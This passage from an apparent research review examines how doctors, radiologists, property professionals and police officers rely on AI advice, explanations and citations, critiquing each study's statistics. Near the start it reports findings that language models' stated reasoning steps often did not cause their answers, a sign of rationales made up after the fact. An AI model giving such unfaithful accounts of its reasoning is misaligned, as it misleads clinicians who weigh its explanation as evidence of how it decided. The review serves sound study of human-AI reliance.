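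Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the models' stated reasons had led to their answers. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, which they interpret as a sign that many of the stated steps had not led to the answer.

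That figure probably makes the models look less faithful than they were. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One describes a baby with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. A doctor who had used all four clues would probably give the same answer with one hidden. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

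Removing steps lowered the models' overall accuracy slightly, by between one and five percentage points. The researchers also report that removing steps helped the models more often than it harmed them, but this is misleading because they calculated harm as a share of the questions a model had first answered correctly, and help as a share of those it had first answered wrongly. ChatGPT-5 had answered only eight questions wrongly, so a few lucky corrections produced a high rate of help. The hint test is better evidence of unfaithful reasoning because the researchers knew what had changed the answer.

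Doctors can't run such tests while reading an answer, and an answer can be correct and complete even though the stated reasoning did not cause it, according to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026). Asking again may not reveal this. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on 150 medical exam questions and concluded that consistent answers, and agreement between models, can mask reasoning made up after the fact. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve the problem, according to *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a review of the field.

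An unfaithful rationale can still be useful. If it mentions a rash that the doctor had overlooked, the rash is evidence regardless of how the AI reached its answer. But the doctor would be wrong to treat a sound rationale as proof that the AI reached its answer soundly, and to give the AI's agreement the weight of an independent opinion.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Citations should avoid part of this problem, because physicians can check a source whether or not the model used it. The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues tested how physicians use citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions by 46 physicians, who corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

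Chanda and colleagues had physicians answer a question, review the AI's answer with the passages it cited, and then give a final answer. During the review, physicians marked whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and were told to judge this separately from whether they thought the answer was correct. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that a famous title would not influence the ratings, and highlighted the sentences relevant to the question.

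Physicians treated the AI's answer very differently depending on whether they thought a citation supported it:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer (RAIR) | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Physician first right, AI wrong: kept own answer (RSR) | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

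When physicians saw support, they switched to the AI's answer in 77% of cases where it was right and 65% of cases where it was wrong. With so few wrong answers, that difference could be due to chance, so we can't tell whether physicians were distinguishing right answers from wrong ones at all. Chanda and colleagues think physicians accepted passages that were on the right topic but did not establish the answer. For example, a passage might recommend a drug for the patient's disease without covering patients who are pregnant. Looking up a reference can expose an invented one, like those that have embarrassed lawyers, but it only confirms that a passage like this exists.

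Perceived support was still a useful sign that the AI was right. In the disagreements where either the physician or the AI was right, the AI was right in 84% of those with perceived support (121 of 144) and 67% of those without (50 of 75). Physicians ended up with the right answer in 101 of the 144 supported cases. They would have been right in 121 if they had always switched to the AI's answer, and in 23 if they had never switched. Teaching physicians to distrust supported answers in general would therefore have lost far more right answers than it saved. They need a way to recognise the few supported answers that are wrong.

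We can't conclude from the table that the citations caused the physicians to switch. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign support; the physicians judged it themselves after seeing the AI's answer, so physicians who already doubted their own answers may have read the passages more generously. The physicians may also have been less sure of their first answers on the questions where they saw support. The two groups of wrong AI answers contain only 23 and 25 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% figure runs from 17.2% to 52.6%.

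The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's answers without citations. Flawed advice can mislead physicians even when it has no citations, as it did in an earlier trial with physicians trained to use AI. To isolate the effect of citations, Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that merely match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages at all.

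The study's existing data could also test for confirmation bias more directly. Physicians rated the citations for every question, including questions where the AI's answer matched their own first answer. If they marked similar passages as supportive more often when the answers matched, that would suggest they were interpreting the evidence to favour their own view.

In practice, physicians may check citations less than they did here, where they had to rate every passage before they could continue. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click on a link to the source. Those were ordinary web users, and a physician treating a patient has more reason to look. But Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which people without expertise reported more trust in AI answers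 with citations, even when the citations were random, so a citation may reassure people who never open it.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The best result for written reasoning comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 US radiologists averaging 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, typing a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

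Spitzer and colleagues randomly divided the radiologists into four groups. One group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, including its mistakes, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation (24 radiologists), a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each (30), or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis (23).

Radiologists with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw just the diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their other results give that conclusion little support:

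| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first or only diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Radiologists' accuracy on matched cases | 89.6% | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with an accurate explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with an inaccurate explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

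The group shown the reasoning received more accurate advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its answers and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. One extra correct case could raise a group's accuracy by up to five points, which is most of the 7.2-point advantage over the group shown only the diagnosis.

The matched cases in the table are those where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Reasoning had no significant advantage on these cases. This comparison isn't decisive, because the percentages suggest that only eight cases qualified and all three groups did well on them. Spitzer and colleagues point out that matching also removes the cases where the AI's help may have mattered most.

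In a regression on all the cases that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with reasoning than with the diagnosis alone (p = 0.016). That is some evidence of a real benefit, but the adjustment doesn't remove the difference between the patients. GPT-4 made its mistakes on different patients in different formats, and some of those patients may have been easier for a radiologist to diagnose without help.

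Radiologists followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses with reasoning and about 28% without, so reasoning did not appear to help them catch errors. The difference was larger for right diagnoses with faulty explanations, which they accepted 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2% of the time with little explanation. Reasoning may therefore have helped by making right answers more convincing, much as text did in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues.

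The radiologists accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was faulty (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%). They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the text. That would be sensible, but it means we can't attribute their accuracy to careful checking of the reasoning.

Lists of possible diagnoses did surprisingly badly. Radiologists usually followed the first item when it was wrong, even though doctors use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early, and GPT-4's list included the correct one in 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of other possibilities. This can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first item was wrong, the right diagnosis was further down the same list. Perhaps the radiologists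 trusted the model's ranking. The wrong diagnoses at the top of the lists may also have been more plausible than those in the other groups, since they came from different cases.

Some of the cases counted in the table as following the AI may have been coincidence. Nobody recorded what the radiologists thought before they saw the advice, so a radiologist who would have made the same mistake alone still counts as having followed it. None of the groups matched the accuracy of the language model working alone, so even the best group fell short of Schemmer and colleagues' standard for appropriate reliance.

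### Does displayed reasoning invite deference?

Lack and colleagues argue that showing people a model's reasoning encourages them to defer to it. Their paper is a conceptual argument with no participants or experiment, so it proposes an explanation to test rather than measuring how professionals behave.

Lack and colleagues start with the language of displayed reasoning. A model may write that it first assumed one thing and then revised the assumption after reconsidering the evidence. Because a careful person describes thinking this way, readers may take the model for a thinker. The researchers don't claim that this is enough to make people defer, because people don't let just anyone calculate a drug dose. People must also believe that the system knows more than they do. Computers already have a reputation for being precise and objective, so one that also seems to reason like a person can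 look like a superior expert.

Lack and colleagues draw on the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's idea that someone who consults an authority may stop weighing the evidence and adopt the authority's view in place of their own. A doctor who did this would defer to the AI instead of weighing its reasons alongside the other evidence about the patient. As an example, they cite a study of children's medicine in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and commented that "the model must know something I don't".

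That remark suggests automation bias, since confirmation bias would have led the doctor to reject the strange reason. Displayed reasoning could encourage either bias, depending on whether the doctor already agreed with the AI.

The evidence doesn't justify Lack and colleagues' recommendation to actively discourage people from asking models to give reasons for their outputs. They cite the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues as evidence that specific explanations seem to make people more likely to follow wrong recommendations. But as described earlier, the difference between explained and unexplained bad advice in that experiment was within the margin of error. The radiologists in Spitzer's experiment also followed wrong diagnoses about as often with reasoning as without it. Removing the reasoning would also prevent doctors from noticing false statements in it about the patient,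 which they are trained to do.

Their more cautious point, that even a perfectly faithful account of how a model reached a wrong answer could still persuade the reader, is harder to dismiss. They also accept that deference depends on the reader. They cite a 2026 skin diagnosis experiment by Xu and colleagues, which compared laypeople with primary care physicians and included explanations written by a language model. Laypeople showed more automation bias when they had explanations, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

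## Do more experienced professionals check less carefully?

In most of the experiments, experienced radiologists follow wrong advice less often than inexperienced ones. This is evidence against the idea that familiar reasons make experts careless, which would make the most experienced professionals the easiest to mislead. But it doesn't prove that they check more carefully, because they may simply be better at the task. Few researchers have recorded what people look at before they decide. Existing recordings suggest that doctors often reject a bad recommendation because it conflicts with a decision they have already made, without studying the explanation more closely.

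"Experienced" can also mean being trained in the task or having many years of practice. A newly qualified radiologist is an expert at reading chest X-rays, while an emergency physician with 20 years of practice is not. Either may be confident or unsure about a particular patient. Training, years of practice and confidence could each affect checking differently, so it helps to look at them separately.

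### Radiologists compared with other doctors

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube et al., 2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from a chest X-ray, a short description and written advice. The researchers varied whether an annotation marked the relevant region of the X-ray, and whether the advice was said to come from an AI or an experienced radiologist. They analysed only six of the X-rays, because one was normal and had nothing to mark, and a technical fault removed the annotations from another.

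Annotations raised the accuracy of the non-radiologists by 5.7 percentage points (p = 0.042) and that of the radiologists by 3.4 points (p = 0.12). Gaube and colleagues concluded that non-task experts benefit considerably from explanations. However, the results don't show that the two groups differ, even though only one gain was significant. The gains differ by about 2 points, and the p-values imply a standard error of roughly 3.5 points for that difference. Radiologists also had less room to improve, and the annotations appeared to help them too on the hardest X-ray.

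All the advice in the experiment was correct, so a doctor who accepted it all without checking would have got every diagnosis right, and the results can't show who checked. They do help to separate training from years of practice. After statistical adjustment, radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.2 times those of the other doctors, while each additional year of professional experience made almost no difference (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.01).

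Gaube's team had used the same patient cases in a 2021 experiment that included wrong advice. Radiologists there rated advice lower when it supposedly came from an AI. But the team reports that participants followed AI and human advice to the same degree, so the radiologists' scepticism affected their ratings more than their decisions. In the 2023 experiment, radiologists rated both sources about equally and were slightly more confident in their diagnoses when the advice was labelled as AI, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale. One possible reason for the change is that they saw no wrong advice this time.

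### Years of experience and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. In the study, 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
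|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for two or three of the 12 mammograms, and the very experienced radiologists did so for five or six. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. Sánchez (2026) reviewed the experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concluded that experience weakened the effect of wrong suggestions but did not remove it.

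The experiment tested how the radiologists responded to advice without explanations. It also doesn't show how well they would have done on the same 12 mammograms without advice. Suppose the very experienced would have been right on 76% of them and the inexperienced on 33%. If nobody who started out wrong ended up right, both groups would have kept about 60% of their correct answers and so had the same RSR. The very experienced group would then have scored higher because it started with more correct answers, even though it was just as likely to abandon them. The real gap in unaided skill may well be smaller, but any gap would explain part of the difference in final scores.

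*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked harmless features as aneurysms. The table shows how often readers rated those scans as unremarkable.

| Readers | Without AI | With the AI's false alarm |
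|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

All three groups were nearly equally accurate without the AI, so unaided accuracy can't explain why they responded so differently to it. This makes the study better evidence than the mammography experiment that experience helps people resist wrong advice. But it had only nine readers, so one or two suggestible people could account for much of the difference between groups.

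The false alarms also show how knowledge might help. One was a funnel-shaped widening where an artery branches, and another was an artery that splits into two channels. Both can look like an aneurysm, so when the AI marks one, the reader sees something that seems to support the mark. A very experienced reader may recognise the feature as harmless, but we can't tell from the ratings whether a reader inspected the mark and dismissed it or simply ignored the AI. In the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, the least experienced readers were also the most susceptible, but there were only two radiologists at each experience level.

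### The autism comparison

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an AI that showed its evidence in more detail. It underlined sentences in a child's medical record that seemed to describe autistic behaviour, linked each one to a diagnostic criterion and suggested a diagnosis based on the number of criteria met. Each of 21 clinicians decided whether to refer four children for an autism evaluation, using the AI for two of them.

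| Correct decisions | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in medical training | 13 of 20 | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Finished medical training | 15 of 22 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |

Leroy and colleagues argue that expertise suppresses automation bias but makes clinicians rely too much on their own judgment. Their samples are too small to support either claim. The evidence on automation bias is a gap between 0 of 4 and 4 of 6, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if training made no difference. The evidence for excessive self-reliance is a difference of two decisions out of 16. They did find a significant interaction between training and whether the AI was right (p = 0.031), but their test treated all 42 decisions made with the AI as independent, although each clinician made two of them.

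The researchers also mistakenly left a sentence in one record stating that the child had autism, while the AI suggested that the child did not. Six of the ten decisions made with wrong AI advice concerned this child, so excluding them leaves only two by trainees and two by fully trained clinicians. Four of the six clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion for this child reached the wrong decision, even though the record contained the correct diagnosis. But so did three of the six who read the same record without the AI.

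### Experience doesn't predict who benefits

Resisting wrong advice is only part of using an AI well. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu et al., 2024) measured the overall benefit of AI for 140 radiologists, who read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients and estimated the probability that the patient had each possible disease. Their error was the distance between the estimate and the true value on a scale from 0 to 100, and the benefit was the reduction in error when they used the AI.

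The AI's effect varied greatly between radiologists. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as showing that neither years of experience nor any other factor clearly predicted who would respond well. Years of experience is a useful predictor to test because it doesn't depend on how someone happens to perform on the day. By contrast, poor unaided performance can look like a predictor of benefit, because a radiologist who does badly on 30 unaided cases through bad luck will probably improve on the next 30 whether or not the AI helps.

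Yu and colleagues' finding is compatible with that of Dratsch and colleagues. If experienced radiologists reject more wrong advice than beginners but also more right advice, the two effects can cancel out in the average. Yu and colleagues studied AI predictions without explanations, so their result doesn't show who checks explanations well.

Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate gestational age from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads. The clinicians worked first alone, then with an AI's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation that used heatmaps to match parts of the new image to parts of the AI's training images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, but the second reduction was not statistically significant.

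Six of the ten clinicians did better with explanations than with the estimate alone, and four did worse. The changes ranged from 7.1 days less error to 4.6 days more. Neither age nor clinical experience significantly predicted who would improve, but this is weak evidence that experience doesn't matter. With ten people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so the study could have detected only a very strong relationship. The participants also weren't experts in this task. Sonographers usually estimate gestational age from measurements such as head circumference, and Nicolson and colleagues point out that nobody is trained to estimate it from the look of the image alone.

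The clinicians' comments suggest why the explanations affected them so differently. One wrote that seeing which area the AI used had improved their trust and understanding. That clinician agreed with the AI on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another wrote that the explanations had made them lose interest in the AI's opinion. Their agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days.

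The AI's own average error was only 9.4 days, so clinicians could improve just by following it more often. Clinicians reassured by the explanations would therefore tend to do better than those put off by them, even if none of them had checked anything. That can't explain every clinician's improvement, since another clinician also improved by 7.1 days while agreeing with the AI on only about a third of the images in both rounds.

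### Confident and unsure professionals

Confidence often rises with experience, so the two are easy to confuse. In the autism experiment, fully trained clinicians rated their confidence at an average of 1.48 on a scale where 2 meant "very confident", compared with 0.92 for trainees. The gap narrowed with the AI's help, as trainees' confidence rose from 0.70 to 1.15 while trained clinicians' confidence hardly changed. Trainees' accuracy fell from 65% to 55%, but that is a change of two decisions in 20 and could easily be due to chance. In both groups, confidence was about as high when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

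An experiment in a simulated intensive care ward provides better evidence on what unsure doctors do. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 physicians to assess six patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a working monitor and a paper chart. Each physician chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor, saw the AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation, and then chose again. For two patients, the AI recommended extreme doses that the researchers considered unsafe.

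Physicians said they would stop the AI from giving its doses automatically in 83% of the unsafe cases and 29% of the safe ones. For unsafe doses, the rate was 79% among juniors, who had less than five years of intensive care experience, and 83% among seniors, a difference that was not statistically significant. Juniors asked for a second opinion much more often, in 70% of cases compared with 28% for seniors. Festor and colleagues found that juniors chose to stop the AI, ask for help or both in 94% of the unsafe cases, and seniors in 91%.

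The physicians who moved their doses furthest towards the AI's unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion. Uncertainty therefore made physicians easier to sway but also more likely to involve someone who could catch the mistake. A hospital that removed senior support because an AI was available would lose this protection.

Seniors seem to check with colleagues less than juniors do, but this is only one kind of checking. The gap may reflect ordinary hospital practice more than attitudes to AI, because juniors are expected to ask for help as part of their job, and physicians requested a second opinion in 40% of cases before they had seen any AI advice.

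The researchers also tested social pressure. After one of the two unsafe recommendations, a researcher playing the bedside nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Only two physicians switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it. Both were juniors, but two people are too few to show that juniors are generally easier to persuade.

### What doctors look at when advice is unsafe

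A correct final decision doesn't reveal how someone reached it. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) argues that researchers also need to know whether people went back to the original evidence. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, recorded where 19 of the physicians in the simulated ward looked. The AI's screen showed its recommended doses alongside these explanations:

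- how much better the AI rated its doses than the alternatives
- how it expected the change in dose to affect the patient's risk of dying
- the five factors that mattered most
- the three past examples that had influenced it most.

Physicians made an average of 962 eye fixations on the AI screen when the doses were unsafe and 704 when they were safe (p = 0.002), so they evidently noticed that something was wrong. An average of 94 of these fixations were on the explanations when the doses were unsafe and 75 when they were safe, which was not a significant difference. Nagendran and colleagues concluded that the explanations did not appear to rescue physicians from unsafe advice.

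That conclusion is stronger than the eye-tracking data support. Average fixations rose from 75 to 94, or about a quarter, and the researchers acknowledge having too few participants to detect a difference. If the averages are for each explanation, as they seem to be, the four explanations together received about 76 of the 258 extra fixations. The physicians may well have looked at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe.

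The explanations also gave physicians little reason to keep looking. Nagendran and colleagues showed the same explanations for a patient whether the recommended doses were safe or unsafe, so even a physician who read every line would have learned little about the mistake. The experiment shows where physicians turned when advice looked wrong, but not whether an informative explanation would have helped.

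Physicians didn't look at the patient's chart or monitor more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues see no outward sign that the physicians wanted to find out why the advice might be unsafe. But these physicians had just examined the patient and chosen their own doses, so they could check the advice against those. Someone who has decided on a low dose doesn't need to reread the chart to reject an extremely high one.

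This is an efficient way to catch an extreme recommendation, but not to catch a mistake that the doctor and the AI share. By design, the experiment included no shared mistakes. It also can't show whether seniors check differently from juniors, because only six of the 19 physicians with eye-tracking data were seniors.

The researchers also couldn't have learned much about checking from a questionnaire. Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of each kind of explanation didn't correlate with how much they had looked at it.

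### Experienced readers and missed cancers

The eye-tracking study of mammography mentioned earlier, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, is more troubling because its readers had a median of 14 years' experience. With the AI, these readers found far fewer of the cancers it missed than they had found without it, so long experience evidently didn't protect them from this kind of error.

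In AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane interprets the eye movements as showing that the visual search contracted, but the contraction was small. According to AuntMinnie, fixations fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second and their average duration from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Multiplying the two gives roughly a tenth less time spent looking. Sensitivity fell by almost half, so the AI's failure to flag cancers seems to have affected the readers' judgment more than their visual search. They probably still looked at many of the cancers but decided not to report them.

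By contrast, when the AI wrongly marked healthy mammograms, readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. In one example, six of ten readers saw a suspicious area on a normal mammogram without AI, but only two did after the AI had placed three marks on it. The marks' suspicion scores of 35% or less may have reassured the readers. Practice could also have contributed, because every reader saw the mammograms without AI first, but it should have helped them find the missed cancers too.

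Experienced readers may therefore check what an AI marks more critically than what it leaves unmarked. Consistent with this, readers took a median of 25 seconds when the AI placed no marks and 34 seconds when it placed four or more. But mammograms with many marks may also have been harder to read, which could explain some of the extra time.

A short or narrow search can still be careful. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) tracked the eye movements of 12 breast radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* reports that they looked at less of the breast with AI but performed better. They took about as long with AI (30.8 seconds) as without it (29.4 seconds), so they may have spent more of their time on the areas that mattered. In the ultrasound experiment, explanations didn't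 significantly change the time per image either (19.6 seconds, against 17.2 with the AI's estimate alone). These averages combine people of different experience levels, so they can't show whether experts check faster or slower than beginners.

### When experts give an AI too little weight

Resisting wrong advice is valuable only if experts still accept correct advice. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment.

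Experts who give an AI's estimates too little weight can end up less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose a radiologist's probability estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 15 points, the AI's have a standard deviation of 10, and the two sets of errors are uncorrelated. The best weighted average gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.69 and reduces the standard deviation to 8.3. A radiologist who gives the AI a weight of only 0.3 ends up at 10.9, which is better than working alone but worse than adopting the AI's estimate every time.

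If the radiologist's and the AI's errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the AI would rise to about 0.86, because the radiologist's less accurate estimate would add little new information. An expert can therefore give an AI too little weight on average and still be too reassured when its answer matches their own.

The clinicians in the ultrasound experiment also tended to err by rejecting the AI's advice. With explanations, they ignored it when it was closer to the truth about twice as often as they followed it when it was further away. This doesn't prove they were prejudiced against the AI, because it was much more accurate than they were, so they had far more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

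In the simulated ward, physicians would have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If they behaved the same way with an AI whose advice was unsafe 5% of the time, out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 275 safe ones and let through eight or nine unsafe ones. That trade-off may be acceptable in intensive care, where a doctor who rejects a safe dose will usually prescribe another reasonable one. It is much more dangerous for a radiologist to dismiss an AI's correct warning about a cancer, because the patient may go home without further tests.

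## Does the same thing happen outside medicine?

In two experiments, property professionals and police officers also tended to favour AI advice that matched what they already thought, much as doctors have in other studies. But neither experiment included deliberately wrong advice, so we can't tell how often these professionals would accept it. Another study tested fingerprint examiners with a computer ranking that could mislead them, but it gave them no explanations.

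### Property professionals and the price of a flat

Wan and colleagues had to infer what the job-centre counsellors believed, but Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) measured beliefs directly in *Expl(AI)ned*. They asked 153 people from the real estate industry to estimate the asking price per square metre of real German flats. The flats differed in three ways: whether they were in Frankfurt or Cologne, whether they had a balcony, and how many people in the district voted Green.

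Participants first used sliders to show how many euros each attribute added to or subtracted from the price. They then priced eight more flats. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's price estimate, and some saw the estimate with SHAP values for the three attributes. Finally, everyone set the sliders again without help. The AI was a real model trained on 4,975 listings, and the researchers planted no errors.

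The AI's price estimate alone hardly affected what participants believed. Their sliders moved by an average of €165, compared with €166 for people who had no AI. With explanations, the sliders moved by €299.

Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming a belief if both said that the attribute raised the price, or both said that it lowered it. Their regressions imply these weights on the explanation in participants' final beliefs:

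| | Explanation contradicted the belief | Explanation confirmed the belief |
|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Beliefs held with low confidence | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Beliefs held with high confidence | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Confident participants gave confirming explanations no more weight than unsure participants did. They differed in how they treated contradiction, which they largely discounted.

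Even so, a contradicting explanation could change someone's mind. Suppose one participant believes a high share of Green voters raises the price by €200, another believes it lowers it by €200, and both see an explanation that puts the effect at +€652. The model for all beliefs gives the original belief a weight of 0.49. Ignoring the model's other terms, the first participant would end up at about +€404 and the second at about +€99. The second would give the explanation less weight but move further, from a negative effect to a positive one.

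Bauer and colleagues interpret the uneven weights as confirmation bias, reasoning that a rational person would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with them. But as in the pathology experiment, unequal weights can be sensible when people don't know how reliable the advice is. To show bias, the researchers would have to find out how often the explanations that contradicted confident experts were wrong about the market.

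The effect of confidence is also less certain than it appears in the table. Confirmation added 0.30 to the weight for confident beliefs and 0.11 for the others, but the difference between the two has a standard error of about 0.12. The data come from only 59 people, each of whom gave 12 answers about the same three attributes.

At the end, all participants priced one flat without any help. It was in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different housing market.

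| Average estimate per square metre in Chemnitz | Had worked alone | Had seen AI prices | Had seen AI prices with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few Green voters in the district | €4,752 | €5,141 | €3,140 |
| Many Green voters in the district | €5,231 | €4,600 | €6,092 |
| Difference | €479 | −€541 | €2,952 |

The explanations showed a difference of about €1,265 between such districts in Frankfurt and Cologne. Participants who saw these explanations then applied more than twice that difference to a cheaper city that the AI had no information about. Wan and colleagues had argued that users mistake an explanation of an algorithm for a description of the world, and these participants seem to have done so.

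Their estimates were not significantly more or less accurate than the other groups', so we can't conclude that the explanations made them worse at their jobs. Each average in the table probably comes from fewer than 30 people, and the increase for districts with many Green voters was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

In a separate experiment with 607 laypeople, Bauer and colleagues found that an explanation that confirms people's beliefs can also lead them to reject correct advice. Participants decided whether to invest with borrowers, using an AI's prediction of whether each borrower would repay. They already tended to avoid very competitive borrowers, and the LIME explanations showed that competitiveness counted against a borrower. When the AI correctly predicted that a very competitive borrower would repay, participants who saw explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared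 with 21.2% for those who saw only the prediction.

The AI's repayment prediction already included competitiveness, so these participants were in effect counting it twice. A doctor could make the same mistake by reading "age 84" on a list of factors and raising a risk estimate that already included the patient's age. The study of property professionals couldn't show whether experts do this, because the professionals set prices instead of accepting or rejecting a prediction.

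### Police officers and escape routes

In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested how 124 Dutch police officers responded to AI advice that matched or contradicted their own judgment. The officers read up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, they chose between two places to wait for the fleeing suspects, and a mock AI recommended one of them.

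The researchers had interviewed other officers to learn which place police would expect to be right. In the robbery, it was the place near the motorway, because these robbers almost always escape in fast cars. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a one-sentence reason for it. They rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

| Average trust | Without explanation | With explanation |
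|---|---|---|
| Advice fitted police judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Advice went against police judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted advice significantly more when it matched police judgment (p = 0.003), while explanations had no significant effect (p = 0.33). Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust AI recommendations only when they confirm what the officers already thought. That conclusion is too strong, because officers rated even the contrary advice nearly 5 out of 7 on average.

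The experiment is also a small test of the idea that experts accept familiar reasons too easily. For the expected place in the robbery, the AI explained that robbers often flee by motorway, which officers already knew. For the other place, it gave the less familiar reason that suspects could not then escape into the neighbouring town. If familiar reasons made experts more accepting, explanations should have raised trust most when the advice was expected. Instead, they made no difference to trust in expected advice and raised trust in unexpected advice by 0.25 points. The interaction was not statistically significant (p = 0.42), so explanations may well have had the same effect in both cases, but the results do not support the idea.

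Neither place was the right answer, so the experiment can't separate bias from justified confidence in what officers already knew. The researchers also judged agreement by what other officers had said rather than by what each participant thought.

We also learn little about what officers would do. Agreement raised trust by an estimated 0.38 points, and each extra point multiplied the odds of following the advice by about 1.28. For example, if an officer had a 60% chance of following the advice, that rise in trust would increase it to about 62%. Agreement could have influenced choices in other ways, but to tell, we would need to know where officers would have gone without advice. Selten and colleagues had a group that received no recommendation, but left it out of their analysis because it wasn't suited to testing their hypotheses.

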